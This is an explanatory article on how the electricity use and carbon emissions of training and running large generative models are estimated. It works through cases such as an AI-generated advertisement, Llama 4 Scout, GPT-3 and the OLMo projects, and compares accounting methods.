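# Energy and material costs of training large generative models, and why creative uses rarely report them

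## What is counted when a model's costs are counted

Training a large generative model means running a very long computation that sets the model's parameters (its internal numbers) from existing text, images, sound or video. The computation takes electricity, specialised chips, buildings to house them and usually water to cool them. Producing something with the finished model, called inference, takes more of these resources. Estimates express these costs in kilowatt-hours of electricity, litres of water or, most often, kilograms of greenhouse gas. Developers publish few of the numbers needed for an estimate, so two reasonable estimates of the same work can differ by a factor of ten.

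Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement of 2025 took 70,000 AI-generated video clips, according to its creators. Ketan Joshi, who writes on climate and energy, estimated the electricity at 70 megawatt-hours, about what seven American households use in a year, and the emissions at 27 tonnes. *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), by the climate consultancy Carbon Trust with funding from the BBC, Spotify, Sky and Netflix, puts the emissions at 2.6 tonnes after changing a few assumptions about the electricity per prompt and the length and resolution of the clips. The lower figure covers only the electricity used to generate the clips and excludes everything that came before, including training the model.

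### The stages of a model's life

To build a video model, a developer first downloads and stores millions of clips and pictures, removes duplicates and unusable material, and often uses a second model to write a description of each remaining item. This stage mostly requires disk drives, network equipment and ordinary processors, plus the electricity to run them.

Engineers next run experiments, in which they train small versions of the model, compare designs, and start again when some fail. These trials run on the same expensive chips as the final model, and a count that begins with the final run leaves them out.

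When people ask what a model cost, most are thinking of the final training run. Thousands of chips work on one model for weeks or months, packed closely together because they constantly exchange results. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could by 2027 have the peak power demand of 65 households. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. Power demand can also swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth it. The materials needed for a training run therefore include batteries, transformers and power electronics (some of which depend on critical minerals from a few producers), as well as the chips and their memory.

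Training happens once per version, but generating each clip uses more energy, even if nobody keeps the clip. If each of the 70,000 Coca-Cola clips ran for 5.4 seconds, the length used for the lower estimate, the makers generated 105 hours of footage for one minute on screen. Generating a clip can involve several companies. Carbon Trust distinguishes the developer that builds a model, the operator that runs the data centre, the provider that sells access and the user who types the prompt. One firm can fill several of these roles, but Leonardo, for example, sells access to Google's Veo video model. A provider in that position may never see an electricity reading for the clips it sells.

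When a model is retired, deleting its parameters takes almost no resources, and the chips that trained it are used for its successor. The owner resells, recycles or scraps the chips later, when they break or when newer ones make them uneconomic to run. A chip may serve many models, and one model may use many generations of chips. Attributing the manufacture of hardware to a particular model therefore requires deciding what share of the hardware's life that model used.

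### Units

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour measures how much it has used. A chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 700 watt-hours, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for the consumption of whole countries and industries. The lower estimate for the Coca-Cola advertisement assumes 90 watt-hours per clip, roughly what a 1,000-watt microwave oven uses in five and a half minutes. At that rate, 70,000 clips use 6.3 MWh. Joshi's figure of 70 MWh works out to 1 kWh per clip.

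A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Multiplying one two-by-two grid of numbers by another takes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 FLOP. Training a large model takes an enormous number of these operations, and developers and regulators use the total as a measure of the model's size. The total doesn't measure energy, because newer chips use less electricity per operation. *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks computing trends, estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the same number of operations takes nearly 30% less electricity on each new year's hardware. Estimating energy use from a FLOP count therefore requires knowing which chips were used and how busy they were.

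The chips are also only part of the load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity of a data centre divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. If a site draws 12 megawatts and its computers receive 10, the PUE is 1.2, and the other 2 megawatts go to uses such as cooling, power conversion and lighting. PUE does not show how power is used inside the servers, where memory, ordinary processors, network cards and fans also draw power. Epoch AI found that AI chips account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, that would leave about 43% of the total for the other computing equipment. An estimate that only multiplies the chips' power by the PUE would miss all of that equipment's power. PUE also does not measure water use, which can rise when a site lowers its PUE through evaporative cooling.

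To convert electricity use into emissions, an estimator multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the supply, meaning the greenhouse gas that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour. The result is in kilograms or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts different gases on one scale. Methane, the main component of natural gas, traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but stays in the air for less time. A kilogram of it counts as about 30 kilograms of CO2e because it warms the planet about as much as that mass of carbon dioxide over a century.

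The table below applies three carbon intensities to 1 MWh and to the two electricity estimates for the advertisement. One is the US average that Carbon Trust used, 0.41 kg per kWh. The other two are round numbers for a grid powered mainly by hydropower and nuclear plants and a grid powered mainly by coal.

| Electricity | Clean grid (0.03 kg/kWh) | US average (0.41 kg/kWh) | Coal-heavy grid (0.70 kg/kWh) |
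|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MWh | 30 kg | 410 kg | 700 kg |
| 6.3 MWh (lower estimate) | 0.19 t | 2.6 t | 4.4 t |
| 70 MWh (higher estimate) | 2.1 t | 28.7 t | 49 t |

Joshi's 27 tonnes implies a carbon intensity of about 0.39, close to the US average, so the disagreement over the advertisement is almost entirely about electricity per clip. But location could have mattered more. The higher electricity estimate produces less CO2e on the clean grid than the lower estimate does on the American grid. A carbon figure reported without the electricity use and the grid is therefore hard to check and nearly impossible to compare with another.

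### Running the hardware and making it

All the emissions discussed so far are operational, meaning they come from the electricity that runs the hardware. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and the buildings. They include emissions from mining, chip fabrication, and the production of steel and concrete. Analysts usually spread embodied emissions over the equipment's expected working life and assign each job a share based on the hours it uses the equipment.

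A life cycle assessment (LCA) is meant to add the two together, within a boundary that the analyst has to state. For a single clip, 90 watt-hours on the US grid produce about 37 grams of CO2e, while Carbon Trust estimates the full life cycle impact of a 5.4-second 720p clip on the same grid at around 50 to 100 grams. This estimate includes embodied emissions and a portion of the model's training, and most of its range comes from the size of the training emissions and the rule for dividing them among outputs. At that rate, 70,000 clips would produce between 3.5 and 7 tonnes, under the same assumption about how the makers worked.

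Cleaner electricity reduces only operational emissions. On the clean grid in the table, the 90 watt-hours would produce under 3 grams of CO2e, while the emissions from making the chips would not change. Embodied emissions are therefore a small part of the total for a data centre that runs on coal and may be the larger part for one that runs on hydropower. CO2e does not measure water or land use. St. John (2026), in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*, reported for the Associated Press that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked AI companies in June 2026 to disclose their emissions, water use and land use.

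### Two ways to count the carbon in electricity

A company can choose between two carbon intensities when it converts the same number of kilowatt-hours into emissions. The location-based method uses the average mix of the grid where the data centre stands. The market-based method uses the contracts the company has signed. If it has bought certificates or a long-term supply of wind power, it may count that much of its consumption at or near zero emissions, regardless of what the local power stations were burning.

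Suppose a developer uses 10,000 MWh to train a model on a coal-heavy grid with an emission factor of 0.70 kg per kWh. The run emitted 7,000 tonnes by the location-based method. If the developer also holds contracts for 9,000 MWh of wind power generated in the same year, the market-based method counts that power at zero and applies the grid factor only to the remaining 1,000 MWh. The developer then reports 700 tonnes, which is 90% less. (Strict practice would apply a somewhat higher factor to the remainder, to exclude wind power that buyers have already claimed.) If the wind farm was already running and would have sold its output anyway, the contracts did not change how much coal the power stations burned.

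A good argument for the market-based method is that it credits a developer whose fifteen-year contract may be the reason a bank agreed to finance a wind farm. The location-based method gives that developer no more credit than a neighbour that did nothing. However, the market-based method gives the same credit for a cheap certificate from an old hydroelectric dam. It also commonly matches supply and demand over a whole year, so solar power from a July afternoon can be counted against consumption on a January night. For comparing two models, or a generated clip with a filmed one, the location-based figure is the better guide to actual emissions, while the market-based figure is mainly evidence about a company's purchasing. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most large companies follow, asks them to report both where such contracts exist.

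Neither number measures how much lower emissions would have been without the training run. Grid operators meet extra demand with whichever plant can turn up its output, often a gas plant, and that plant's emissions can differ a good deal from the grid's average. When a data centre's owner burns gas on site to generate power, the emissions are direct, like those from a company's own boiler, and wind contracts do not offset them in either method. The IEA expects the capacity of natural gas plants at data centres to reach between 15 and 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

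The electricity physically supplied to data centres as a whole still comes mostly from fossil fuels and nuclear power. St. John gives the current mix as about 30% coal, 27% renewables, 26% natural gas and 15% nuclear. Many large technology companies have pledged to run on cleaner sources, and Guterres asked AI companies to commit to renewable electricity by 2030. Whether a company could meet such a commitment with contracts alone depends on which of the two methods its auditors apply.

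### The global scale

Data centres of every kind used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The agency's 2026 update gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. The 2025 total is 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of world consumption given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Consumption grew by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% in those built mainly for AI. The IEA expects the AI-focused centres to triple their consumption by 2030.

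The agency's newest outlook, from November 2026, raises the projection slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in the same outlook, rising 70% by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). If both projections start from about the same year, the average kilowatt-hour used by a data centre would emit nearly a fifth less CO₂ by then.

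AI's share is harder to determine. In its central projection, the agency expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than triple their 2025 use. This implies a little under 155 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of the total. But the category is based on the type of data centre rather than the workload, so it excludes AI that runs on conventional servers and combines training with inference.

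Most news about new data centres gives figures in gigawatts, which measure the maximum power a site can draw rather than the electricity it uses. Epoch AI put the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. Running at full capacity for a year, they would use 263 TWh, far more than the IEA's figures imply for 2025. The two estimates are probably compatible, since much of that capacity was added during the year and data centres fill up with servers gradually. Working out how much electricity went into a particular model requires meter readings or a good estimate of the computing done at the site.

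## How the electricity of a training run is estimated

There are three ways to work out how much electricity a training run uses. Metering records the power the machines draw while they work. The GPU-hour method multiplies the number of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) by an assumed power per chip. When the developer has not published the GPU-hours, the FLOP method estimates them from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Only the developer or the data centre can meter a run, so outsiders depend on the other two methods.

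### Metering

Nvidia's AI chips make their own power readings available through a software library, and a program can sample them at regular intervals during training. Carbontracker, a tool that Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) introduced in *Carbontracker*, samples the AI chips, the ordinary processors and the memory, then applies this formula:

energy = PUE × sum over all devices of (average power × running time)

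Eight chips averaging 600 watts each and two processors averaging 200 watts each draw 5.2 kilowatts in total. A 100-hour run at a PUE of 1.2 therefore uses 624 kWh.

The chip readings are fairly accurate. Nvidia gives their error as plus or minus 5%, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate test that confirms it. The bigger problem is that the software cannot measure some of the equipment. Anthony and colleagues found almost no software for measuring anything beyond chips, processors and memory, so their totals leave out network cards, disks and fans. Multiplying by PUE does not account for these. A meter on the server's power supply measures everything inside the server, but not the network switches between servers.

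The choice of PUE can affect the estimate more than sensor error does. Carbontracker originally used a world average of 1.58, while Google reported 1.10 for its data centres in 2020. Using Carbontracker's default for a training run in those data centres would have overestimated its electricity use by 44%.

Idle machines also draw power. Anthony and colleagues attribute it to whoever reserved the machines, reasoning that nobody would have built them without users. A meter that starts and stops with the training program misses the electricity used while chips wait for a repair or stand by as spares. Power readings must be recorded at the time because they typically can't be retrieved months or years later, according to Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*.

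### GPU-hours times power

Cloud companies usually bill for training by the number of chips and the hours of use, so a developer that never measured a watt still knows its GPU-hours. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the calculation:

kWh = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000

Average power is the difficult part to estimate. Without measurements, estimators commonly use thermal design power (TDP), the maximum power the maker designed the hardware for. For Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, this is 700 watts. But Nvidia rates a complete server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip including the server's other parts.

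Imran Latif and colleagues trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on one such server and measured a median power draw of 7.92 kilowatts, or 990 watts per chip (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). For this job, the chip rating is therefore 29% too low and the server rating 29% too high. Lighter jobs on the same machine drew medians of 4.68 and 6.26 kilowatts.

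Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published readings from another operator's servers. Even demanding training jobs drew an average of no more than 76% of the server's rated power. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37%, while a statistical model based on the number of operations per server was off by about 11%. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton suggests 75% of the rating as a rule of thumb and warns that the range around it is wide.

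That correction only makes sense for the server rating. In *Position*, a paper on the footprint of open models, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) assume that chips draw 60 to 80% of their TDP when no measurement exists. For an H100, this means 420 to 560 watts. That may well be right for the chip alone, but it is about half of what the server drew per chip in the Brookhaven test. Scaling down the chip rating and then applying PUE, without adding the power used by the rest of the server, further lowers an estimate that was already too low.

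GPU-hours are also less of a fixed property of a model than they look, because they depend on how many chips share the work. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* reports a test with FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model:

| H100 chips | Running time | GPU-hours | Measured energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 105 hours | 421 | 116 kWh |
| 16 | 32 hours | 516 | 145 kWh |
| 32 | 21 hours | 663 | 174 kWh |

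In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), a run with eight times as many chips finished in a fifth of the time but used 51% more energy, because the chips spent more of their time exchanging results. The chips drew about 270 watts each on average. At 700 watts per chip, the GPU-hour method would have given 295 kWh for the four-chip run, two and a half times the measured value. Four older A100 chips used 121 kWh for the same job, so the newer chips saved a quarter of the time but hardly any electricity.

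### From the model's design

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. During training it must also work backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. This gives the standard approximation:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

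GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³.

The next step converts operations into chip time:

chip-seconds = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Dividing the chip-seconds by 3,600 gives GPU-hours. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the GPU-hour method and has the same uncertainty about power.

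A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to the electricity a training run uses unless it is adjusted for realistic utilisation. Patterson and colleagues compared theoretical with measured operations per watt and found the theoretical value 3.5 times too high for Nvidia's chips and 1.6 times too high for Google's. Nvidia's V100 was theoretically 1.5 times as efficient as Google's TPU v3, but the TPU v3 was twice as efficient when actually training large language models.

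The factor of 6 can also be too low. Shrink That Footprint, a website on carbon footprints, quotes a 2021 calculation by Narayanan and colleagues that training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100 chips, each sustaining 140 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second, would take 34 days, or about 836,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives 625,000 at that speed. Their figure is about a third higher because the chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, which raises the factor from 6 to 8. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, which requires a lot of computation for very long texts.

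Many developers no longer publish the number of tokens they train on. In *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, Pachot and Petit (2026) scale known training runs by parameters and tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter where they have no better figure. That ratio was once good advice for making the most of a fixed amount of computing, but developers now train far longer so that a smaller model performs well. Pachot and Petit estimate that training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 160 MWh. Yet Raza and colleagues report 7.7 million GPU-hours for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the preceding release, Llama 3, together. At 700 watts per GPU, that is 5,400 MWh, and the larger version must account for most of it.

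### Llama 4 Scout by two methods

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. According to the model card, which NVIDIA reproduces in *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, training took 5.0 million GPU-hours on H100s with a TDP of 700 watts. The model has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, and it was trained on about 40 trillion tokens.

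The GPU-hour method takes one line:

5.0 million hours × 0.7 kW = 3,500 MWh

Meta describes its power figure as peak power per chip adjusted for data-centre efficiency, but 700 watts is the chip's rating, with no visible allowance for anything else. A fuller estimate starts from the 990 watts that Latif and colleagues measured. It adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment outside the servers, which is the middle value in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Assuming a PUE of 1.10, the total is about 6,200 MWh.

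For the FLOP method, the compute is 6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion, or 4.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta published no speed for Scout. It did report 390 teraFLOP per second per chip for Behemoth, a much larger model in the same family, which it Meta trained on 32,000 chips with 8-bit numbers. That is about 20% of the H100's theoretical 1,979. At Behemoth's speed:

4.08 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.9 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 1.05 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 2.9 million GPU-hours

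2.9 million hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 2,030 MWh

This is 42% below the 3,500 MWh from the card. Both calculations use 700 watts, so the whole gap comes from the number of GPU-hours. Spread over 5.0 million GPU-hours, the compute implies an average speed of only 227 teraFLOP per second. The same calculation gives 262 for Llama 4 Maverick, Scout's sister model, which also uses 17 billion parameters per token and took 2.38 million GPU-hours to train on 22 trillion tokens. Because the two results are so similar, a misprint in the card is unlikely. Meta's chips probably ran more slowly on these models than on Behemoth, or did work that the formula does not count.

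Several factors could explain the difference between the estimated 2.9 million hours and the reported 5.0 million. If Meta trained Scout with 16-bit numbers, the format in which it released the model, the chips' theoretical speed was half as high. Recomputing intermediate results would by itself raise the estimate to 3.9 million hours. Restarts after hardware failures also use chip time. Scout can read images too, and Meta trained the part that converts them into tokens separately, in conjunction with a frozen Llama model. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, reports that Behemoth also served as a teacher model, and running a teacher takes computing that depends on the teacher's size. The card does not show whether the 5.0 million hours include training the image component or running the teacher.

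For Scout, the GPU-hours are the more reliable starting point because Meta could count them, while the FLOP method uses a speed taken from another model. The 700 watts is the weak input, so the fuller figure of 6,200 MWh is probably closer to the truth than 3,500 MWh, although chips that were idle much of the time may have drawn less than 990 watts.

The emissions depend even more on the location. Lacoste, Luccioni and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions*, found 20 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour at the clean end of North America, in Quebec, and 737 grams at the dirty end, in Iowa. Scout's training would have produced the following on those two grids:

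| Estimate for Llama 4 Scout | Electricity | Quebec | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP method, at Behemoth's speed | 2,030 MWh | 41 t | 1,500 t |
| GPU-hours × chip rating | 3,500 MWh | 70 t | 2,580 t |
| GPU-hours × measured server power, plus networking and PUE | 6,200 MWh | 124 t | 4,570 t |

Meta's own location-based figure is 1,354 tonnes, which implies 387 grams per kilowatt-hour if the run used 3,500 MWh of electricity. Grid figures need as much care as power figures. For Iowa in 2020, Patterson and colleagues used 478 grams per kilowatt-hour, a third less than the value in the table. They also compared two online carbon calculators with their own results for several models. One calculator's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times their emissions figures, and the other's from 0.91 to 2.42 times.

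### Two figures for GPT-3

Published estimates for GPT-3 differ by much more than those for Scout. In 2020, Anthony and colleagues estimated that its training used 189 MWh. A year later, Patterson and colleagues estimated 1,287 MWh, nearly seven times as much. Both groups started from the same 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and the same type of chip, Nvidia's V100.

| Input | Anthony and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
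|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 130 teraFLOP/s (theoretical peak) | 24.6 teraFLOP/s (measured) |
| GPU-hours | 0.67 million | 3.55 million |
| Power per chip | 250 W (TDP) | 330 W (measured, with the rest of the server) |
| PUE | 1.125 | 1.10 |
| Electricity | 189 MWh | 1,287 MWh |

The speed accounts for a factor of 5.3 and the power for a factor of 1.3, while the slightly lower PUE reduces the result by 2%. Together, these give the full factor of 6.8. Anthony and colleagues had no measured speed, so they assumed that the fastest version of the V100 ran at its theoretical peak for the entire job. No training run reaches peak speed, so their estimate of 85 tonnes of CO2e was close to a minimum, although they wrote that training "may emit up to" that amount.

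Patterson and colleagues had better data because OpenAI supplied measurements of speed, power and PUE. Their figure is the one to use, although it covers only the final run. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, gives a third estimate, 933 MWh. This is 28% lower than Patterson's, an ordinary difference for this kind of work. A sevenfold difference usually means that someone used a theoretical maximum instead of an average.

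### When the formula needs changing

Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. Its designers divided much of the network into 16 parts, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. The formula must therefore use only the 17 billion parameters that are active for each token. Using all 109 billion gives 13,000 MWh at Behemoth's speed, but the chips would have needed to sustain 73% of their theoretical peak to finish that much work in 5.0 million hours, which is not credible. GShard, an early Google model of this type, had 619 billion parameters and used 24 MWh in training, far less than the 1,287 MWh used by GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

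Counting only active parameters corrects the estimated number of operations, but not the estimated speed at which the chips perform them. Experts are usually on different chips, and sending tokens between them tends to lower utilisation, so an energy estimate that assumes an ordinary model's utilisation will be too low. For closed models, outsiders often know neither the active nor the total number of parameters.

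Reinforcement learning requires a larger change to the estimate. In this stage, a model generates attempts at problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token, including tokens in attempts that the developer discards. If the model generates four tokens for each one it is trained on, each trained token takes 4 × 2 FLOP per active parameter for generation plus 6 for training, or 14 instead of 6.

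Chip time grows even faster, because a model writes an answer one token at a time and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused. If the chips reach 10% of peak speed while writing and 30% while learning, writing takes 80% of the chip time in this example. Power use differs too. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study by Patel and colleagues in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while running finished language models left about 21%. A good estimate therefore counts the two phases separately, but developers rarely publish how many tokens their models wrote.

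The usual form of the formula does not fit diffusion models, which generate most AI images and video. During training, the developer adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise. Each picture normally passes through the network at one noise level at a time, so training does not repeat the full sequence of denoising steps used to generate an image. But Stable Diffusion v2, an image model with roughly 865 million parameters, reuses many of them at each position of a compressed image grid, so counting each picture as a single token would underestimate the compute by a factor in the hundreds.

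The estimator should instead count the operations in one pass through the network, multiply by about three to include the backward calculation, and multiply again by the number of pictures processed, counting repeats. Stable Diffusion also needs a text encoder, which converts the caption into numbers, and an autoencoder, which compresses the picture. In the standard benchmark that Vercellino and colleagues ran, both run in every training step and add operations. A developer can avoid this repeated work by computing their outputs once and storing them. Some newer diffusion models cut the picture or clip into patches and treat the patches like tokens. The factor of 6 then applies again, but a video clip can have so many patches that attention becomes a large part of the total.

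### Runs with no published inputs

The developers of the largest models publish neither GPU-hours nor parameter and token counts, so estimates of the models' emissions are imprecise. Raza and colleagues give a range of 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Epoch AI starts from whatever is known about a company's hardware. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides this capacity by the rated server power per chip (1,275 watts for an H100, and 1,833 or 1,944 for newer types) plus the 14% for other equipment. It assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales with a delay of a few months. This gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.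 The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

A company's whole fleet of chips also serves users and runs experiments, so an estimate for one model needs the number of chips assigned to it, the length of the run and the utilisation, each of which can be a guess. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest run by multiplying the money invested in the hardware by its computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. The projected compute grows 4.6 times a year.

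Power grows more slowly than compute, because chips become more efficient and longer runs spread the work over more days:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Training runs have become 26 to 50% longer each year. If compute grows 4.6 times a year, efficiency improves by 40% and runs lengthen by 50%, power grows 2.2 times a year (4.6 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5)), which matches the growth Epoch AI found for the largest runs. In August 2025, it estimated that the largest run drew more than 100 megawatts. Many runs already last over 100 days, and Epoch AI expects developers to resist much longer ones, so power may grow by up to 2.9 times a year. It forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, if that much power is available.

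In Epoch AI's July 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) gives about 10²⁶ FLOP for a recent frontier model and says that the power needed has roughly doubled every year. The largest run in Epoch AI's data, as reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky compares the energy of its final training with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Household electricity for such a town would be about 17 GWh, but the FLOP method, with Behemoth's speed and the fuller power figure from the Scout example, gives around 440 GWh for Grok 4. The comparison therefore presumably includes all the energy Americans use, such as fuel for cars and heating.

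A simpler check gives a figure of similar size. A run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 GWh, almost 40 times the higher estimate for Scout.

The newest figures may understate the power draw of the largest runs. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the record in Epoch AI's database, which was still just over 100 megawatts in August 2026. If it had kept growing 2.2 times a year, it would have passed 200 by then. Larger runs are probably missing from the record because no one has enough information to estimate their power draw. Even in 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable new models it counted. Growth may instead have slowed, but that is less likely because the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

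## Experiments, data collection and later versions

Energy estimates for training usually cover only the run that produced the released model. They rarely include the energy used beforehand, when the developer carries out hundreds of experiments and assembles a training set, or afterwards, when the developer and outsiders adapt the model into new versions.

### The "five cars" figure

The most famous figure for AI's emissions comes from an experiment in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) trained several language models for up to a day each and sampled the power draw of the chips and processors. They multiplied the power draw by the full training times the models' developers had reported. They estimated that training the larger version of the Transformer, the design most language models still use, used 201 kWh and emitted 87 kg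 of CO2e.

The same table listed 284 tonnes for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many variations of a design and keeps the ones that perform best. Google researchers had used such a search to improve the Transformer and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues had no power figures for Google's chips, so they calculated how long the search would have taken on eight Nvidia P100s:

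979 million steps ÷ 300,000 steps × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours

At about 1.5 kilowatts and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58, the total energy use is 656 MWh. On the average American grid, this would emit about five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime, including fuel.

The 84 hours is the time the larger Transformer needs for 300,000 steps. For a parallel calculation on Google's chips, the same paper used the training time of a smaller model, so the P100 figure was probably too high. Patterson and colleagues, including the search paper's lead author, later recalculated the estimate from what Google had run. Google had an obvious interest in a lower number, but only Google knew how the search had run. The recalculation found that the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an organisation with average equipment. On Google's chips and in its data centre, the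 emissions were 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the estimate. Patterson and colleagues also calculated that the improved design saved 48 tonnes in the development of a single later model, the chatbot Meena.

By then the 284-tonne figure had spread widely. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) trace it from a tweet of the table by one of the original paper's authors to *MIT Technology Review*, *Forbes* and many other outlets. As it spread, it came to be presented as the emissions from training any AI model. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that they examined in April 2025, nine still said that training a language model emits as much as five cars.

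The 2019 estimate is too high for some models and too low for others to serve as a general figure. It is more than 3,000 times the estimate for the Transformer in the same table. But Google reports 1,248 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family, 40 times the 2019 estimate.

### Counting a whole project

Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of their own projects, a small model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 training jobs, enough to keep about 60 GPUs busy. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours, and the project used 240,000, or 2,000 times as many. That ratio doesn't apply to large models, because repeating a run of several months thousands of times isn't feasible. Developers of large models do most of their testing on smaller ones.

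The best evidence on large models comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models with their data and code. Its first report on the OLMo language models, by Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (*OLMo*, 2024), estimated that training the 7-billion-parameter versions used 239 MWh. The report called its estimates lower bounds because they left out debugging, downtime and the search for good settings.

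In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) then counted most of what was missing. They logged chip power several times a second on one server in each run and scaled the result up to all the servers. The project's 813 development runs used 459 MWh and emitted 159 tonnes of CO2e, while the final runs used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tonnes. Development therefore accounted for about a third of both the energy use and the emissions.

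The line between final and development runs is partly a convention. The "final" runs include six models that the institute trained only for internal experiments and never released. Counting their 84 MWh as development raises development's share to 40%.

A year later the share was far higher. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report on Olmo 3, a later series with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Of 8.34 million GPU-hours, only 1.49 million went into final runs, and the other 82% went into development:

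| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total GPU-hours | Share used for development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

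Morrison and colleagues say development's share of total compute rose from about 50% in the earlier project. The share was a third by their earlier numbers, so the increase is larger than they say. They attribute it to the growing number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. This can only be part of the reason, because the development share of pretraining alone is now twice the earlier figure for the whole project. Some of the growth in emissions comes from better accounting. The Olmo 3 total of 4,251 tonnes is more than eight times the earlier project's 493 tonnes (both including hardware manufacture), but the newer study multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment. Without that factor, the increase is about fivefold.

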